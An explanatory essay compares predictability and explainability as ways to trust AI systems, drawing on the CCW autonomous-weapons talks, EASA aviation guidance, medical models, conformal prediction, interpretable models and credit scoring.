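Governments have been negotiating over autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) worked on possible rules from 2024 to 2026. Its *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited". It also advises states to restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself. Under the text, a weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, including by learning in the field. Such limits make a weapon's behaviour predictable within bounds. The text calls for testing and for controls that people can understand, but it does not require explainability.

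The Stop Killer Robots campaign objected to that omission. Its March statement to the group, *Box IV* (2026), asked for the return of earlier wording on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. By July the draft report included requirements on all four, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC saw them as a way to implement the ban on indiscriminate attacks.

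The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Hours earlier, according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye still listed the paragraph on effects among those worded as obligations, but insisted that these paragraphs only reflected existing law. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that the group's chair presented the report to a preparatory meeting the following week. The chair described a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, and did not mention explainability. Austria complained that the final text lacked important paragraphs and that a few delegations had demanded changes at the last minute. The requirement the chair described is easier to meet than explainability, because an army could learn a weapon's effects from tests without knowing how it selects targets.

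The report's description of an autonomous weapon covers any combination of weapons and other components that can together find and attack a target without intervention by a human operator, which may make testing harder. In a networked system, the sensor that finds the target and the weapon that strikes it may vary with the circumstances, as Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). People cannot always determine the combination in advance, so they may not be able to test it before it is used.

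On 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons and gave experts two years to write them, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia. The September text is not binding, and negotiators may still change its wording on predictability and explanation.

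### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) handles predictability and explainability under separate headings. Its March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them.

For explainability, EASA wants people to get understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system reaches its results, in suitable detail and at the right time. A pilot in flight may need only a brief indication that an output is unreliable. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need more detail, including recorded data to reconstruct what happened.

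EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for evidence that a trained model will perform as required. Certifiers can trace ordinary aircraft software back to written requirements, but not parameters set by training. The developer instead specifies the system's intended operating conditions, shows that the training and test data represent them, and checks that the model works on new data and despite small disturbances. For a camera system that helps pilots find the runway, the conditions might include certain kinds of lighting, weather and runway markings. Learning assurance would establish how well the system works within those conditions, and the pilot could learn from the explanation that glare has taken the system outside them.

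Testing alone cannot support the error rates that aviation demands. Suppose a system runs for *n* hours without failing, and assume that it is equally likely to fail in every hour, independently of the others. The highest failure rate *p* that is still compatible with this record at 95% confidence is given by:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

Three thousand hours without a failure support a claim of at most one failure per thousand hours. For large aircraft, regulators generally want catastrophic failures to happen less than once per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Engineers therefore also rely on backup systems and fixed limits.

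Researchers can sometimes prove that a small network's behaviour stays within a limit. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examined 45 networks of 300 units each, built for an experimental system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft. The software could check every input within a stated range, instead of a sample. It proved, for example, that networks would not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was close, straight ahead and approaching, and it found counterexamples to some other desired properties. Such a proof makes a network predictable within limits without explaining its advice. It covers only the properties that someone thought to specify, and it does not help if a sensor reports the wrong distance.

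### Medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that tested accuracy should matter more than explanation in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone discovered how it works. Theories about the causes of disease are often incomplete or wrong, so a convincing explanation can be a poor guide to what will help patients. In the late 1980s, for example, doctors expected drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats to save lives after a heart attack, but a trial found that the drugs increased deaths. London concludes that regulators should require evidence that a system is accurate and reliable for a specific use, and discourage other uses.

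Critics reply that tests do not cover changed conditions. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a case from the 1990s in which researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A neural network was more accurate than a simple statistical formula (0.86 against 0.77, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). But a readable set of rules trained on the same records included one saying that asthma *lowers* the risk of death.

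The pattern was real because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment had saved many of them. A hospital that relied on the rule to send such patients home would have withdrawn the care that made the rule true. The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients because it might have learned the same pattern, or others that nobody could see.

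Further testing on the same records would only have confirmed the asthma rule. London's standard may still hold here, because it requires evidence about the intended use, and the old records could not show what would happen if the model decided who went home. But a doctor could find the mistake by reading the rules, without a trial that might have exposed it by harming patients.

Readable models can also fail in new places. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a model that many American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At the University of Michigan's hospital, the model scored 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 its developer had reported on the same scale, and it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. The model was a form of logistic regression, which statisticians can usually read, but the developer had not published the details. Even a doctor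 with the whole formula would have had to test the model at a new hospital to find out how often it would fail there.

### Using a second model to forecast failures

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes training a second model to forecast where the first will succeed. The second model learns from past cases and the first model's results on them. It can make a forecast before the first model runs, without access to that model's parameters. It can also forecast outcomes other than accuracy, such as whether a chatbot's reply will break safety rules.

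Suppose a hospital's software gets 900 of 1,000 diagnoses right. The second model marks 700 cases as safe to leave to the software, which gets 686 of them (98%) right. A doctor takes over the other 300, of which the software would have got only 214 right. A rival product gets 920 diagnoses right, but its 80 mistakes follow no discernible pattern. The hospital may prefer the less accurate software, because only 14 of its mistakes would get past the second model. This is why the paper argues that developers should put predictability ahead of performance. The drawback in this example is that a doctor has to handle 300 cases.

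The second model also learns from past data, which is an obvious weakness. If the hospital buys a new scanner, both models may fail on its images, and the second may mark the first one's mistakes as safe with high confidence. The second model may also be a black box, so a patient whose case goes to a doctor might learn only that the software was likely to be wrong.

### Error bounds and their assumptions

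Developers can also guarantee a classifier's error rate. A statistical method called conformal prediction does this by letting the classifier give a set of possible answers instead of one. The developer takes 999 past cases not used in training and ranks them from best to worst by the score the classifier gave the correct answer. The 900th case's score becomes the cut-off. For a new case, the set contains every answer that scores at least as well as the cut-off.

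If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of ranking in the first 900 and so being in the set. This holds for any classifier, including one that nobody can explain, although a poor classifier will produce large, unhelpful sets.

However, the guarantee is an average over all patients. Sets that include the correct diagnosis for 900 of 1,000 patients might do so for 95% of the 800 patients under 70 but only 70% of the 200 older patients. The developer can calculate a separate cut-off for each age group, as long as there are enough cases and someone has thought to check for differences by age. If the patients or the equipment change, the guarantee may no longer hold for any group.

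### Models that people can read from the start

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin argues for abandoning post-hoc explanations in important decisions. She points out that an explanation simpler than the model must sometimes be wrong about it, because otherwise people could use the explanation in place of the model.

Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula that American courts use to assess a defendant's risk of reoffending. She compares it with a short list of rules that a computer found in data from Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant could check the list against his own record and spot a wrong entry.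 He could also see that it counts his age and sex against him, which he might consider unjust even if the rule is accurate.

Researchers disagree about how much accuracy is lost by insisting on readable models. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 that simple models are generally not the most accurate. He also noted in the same essay that very different models often predict about equally well. Rudin builds on this second observation, arguing that if many models are equally good, at least one may be readable. She thinks this is often true of data in tables, where each column already means something. Caruana and colleagues provide some support. On another set of pneumonia records from the same 1990s project, their readable model scored 0.858, while two less readable methods scored 0.846 and 0.849.

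The case for interpretable models is weaker for photographs, sound and free text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself. Some networks compare parts of a photograph with stored examples and show people the matches, but people still cannot follow how the network calculated the similarity. Rudin's most practical proposal would require a company that wants to sell a black box for important decisions to report how accurate the best interpretable alternative is. This does not depend on settling the argument in general. If the interpretable model makes one more mistake per 100 applications, a lender with 100,000 applicants can expect 1,000 more mistakes and decide whether a readable model is worth that.

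SCHUFA, the German credit agency from the 2023 judgment, moved towards a readable model with its simplified 2026 score. The score adds up points for 12 criteria and ranges from 100 to 999. The criteria include payment problems, recent credit enquiries, time at the current address and the age of the oldest credit card. People can look up their points for each criterion, see which ones lose them the most points, and work out how some changes would affect the total. They still cannot predict every loan decision, because lenders set their own thresholds and use other information such as income. The points also do not explain why somebody with an old credit card should be a safer borrower.

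### What a refused applicant would still lack

If the bank from the earlier example adopted only one of these approaches, the woman it refused would lack something different depending on which one it chose.

| Approach | What people could predict | What the applicant would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a stated error bound | The error rate, while new applicants resemble past ones | The reason for her refusal, and any sign of whether it was a mistake |
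| A second model that forecasts failures | The chance of a mistake in cases like hers | The reason, and what she could change |
| A fixed or proven limit | That no decision will cross the limit | Any information about decisions within the limit |
| An interpretable model | Her exact result, if she has the model and the threshold | Evidence that the rule is accurate and fair |

The bank could combine them. With a published points table, she could work out that she has 60 points and needs 90. Default rates for each range of points would show whether the threshold was reasonable. If she thought her income was a poor measure of whether she would repay, she would still need someone with the authority to consider that argument.

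### Decisions that need reasons

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), the philosopher Scott Robbins takes a stricter view, arguing that the need for an explanation comes from the decision, whoever or whatever makes it. Many uses of AI need none, because little depends on a single output. He concludes that people should not delegate decisions that do need one, such as loan refusals, to a black box. A post-hoc explanation would not solve the problem, because someone would have to judge whether its reasons were acceptable. According to Robbins, people who already know which reasons are acceptable could write them into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning.

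That last step goes too far. A bank may know that income and missed payments are acceptable reasons without knowing how many points each should carry. It can let an algorithm set the points using data from past loans, then publish the resulting table. Machine learning is compatible with acceptable reasons here because people chose the factors and can read the table. Robbins's argument is much stronger against a network that finds its own factors.

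The bank could also follow Robbins by returning the decision to a loan officer. The applicant could then ask for the reasons and dispute them. But two officers may treat the same application differently, and an officer may give a respectable reason that was not the real one. The applicant might get a better explanation than the network could provide but be less able to predict the result if she applied again.
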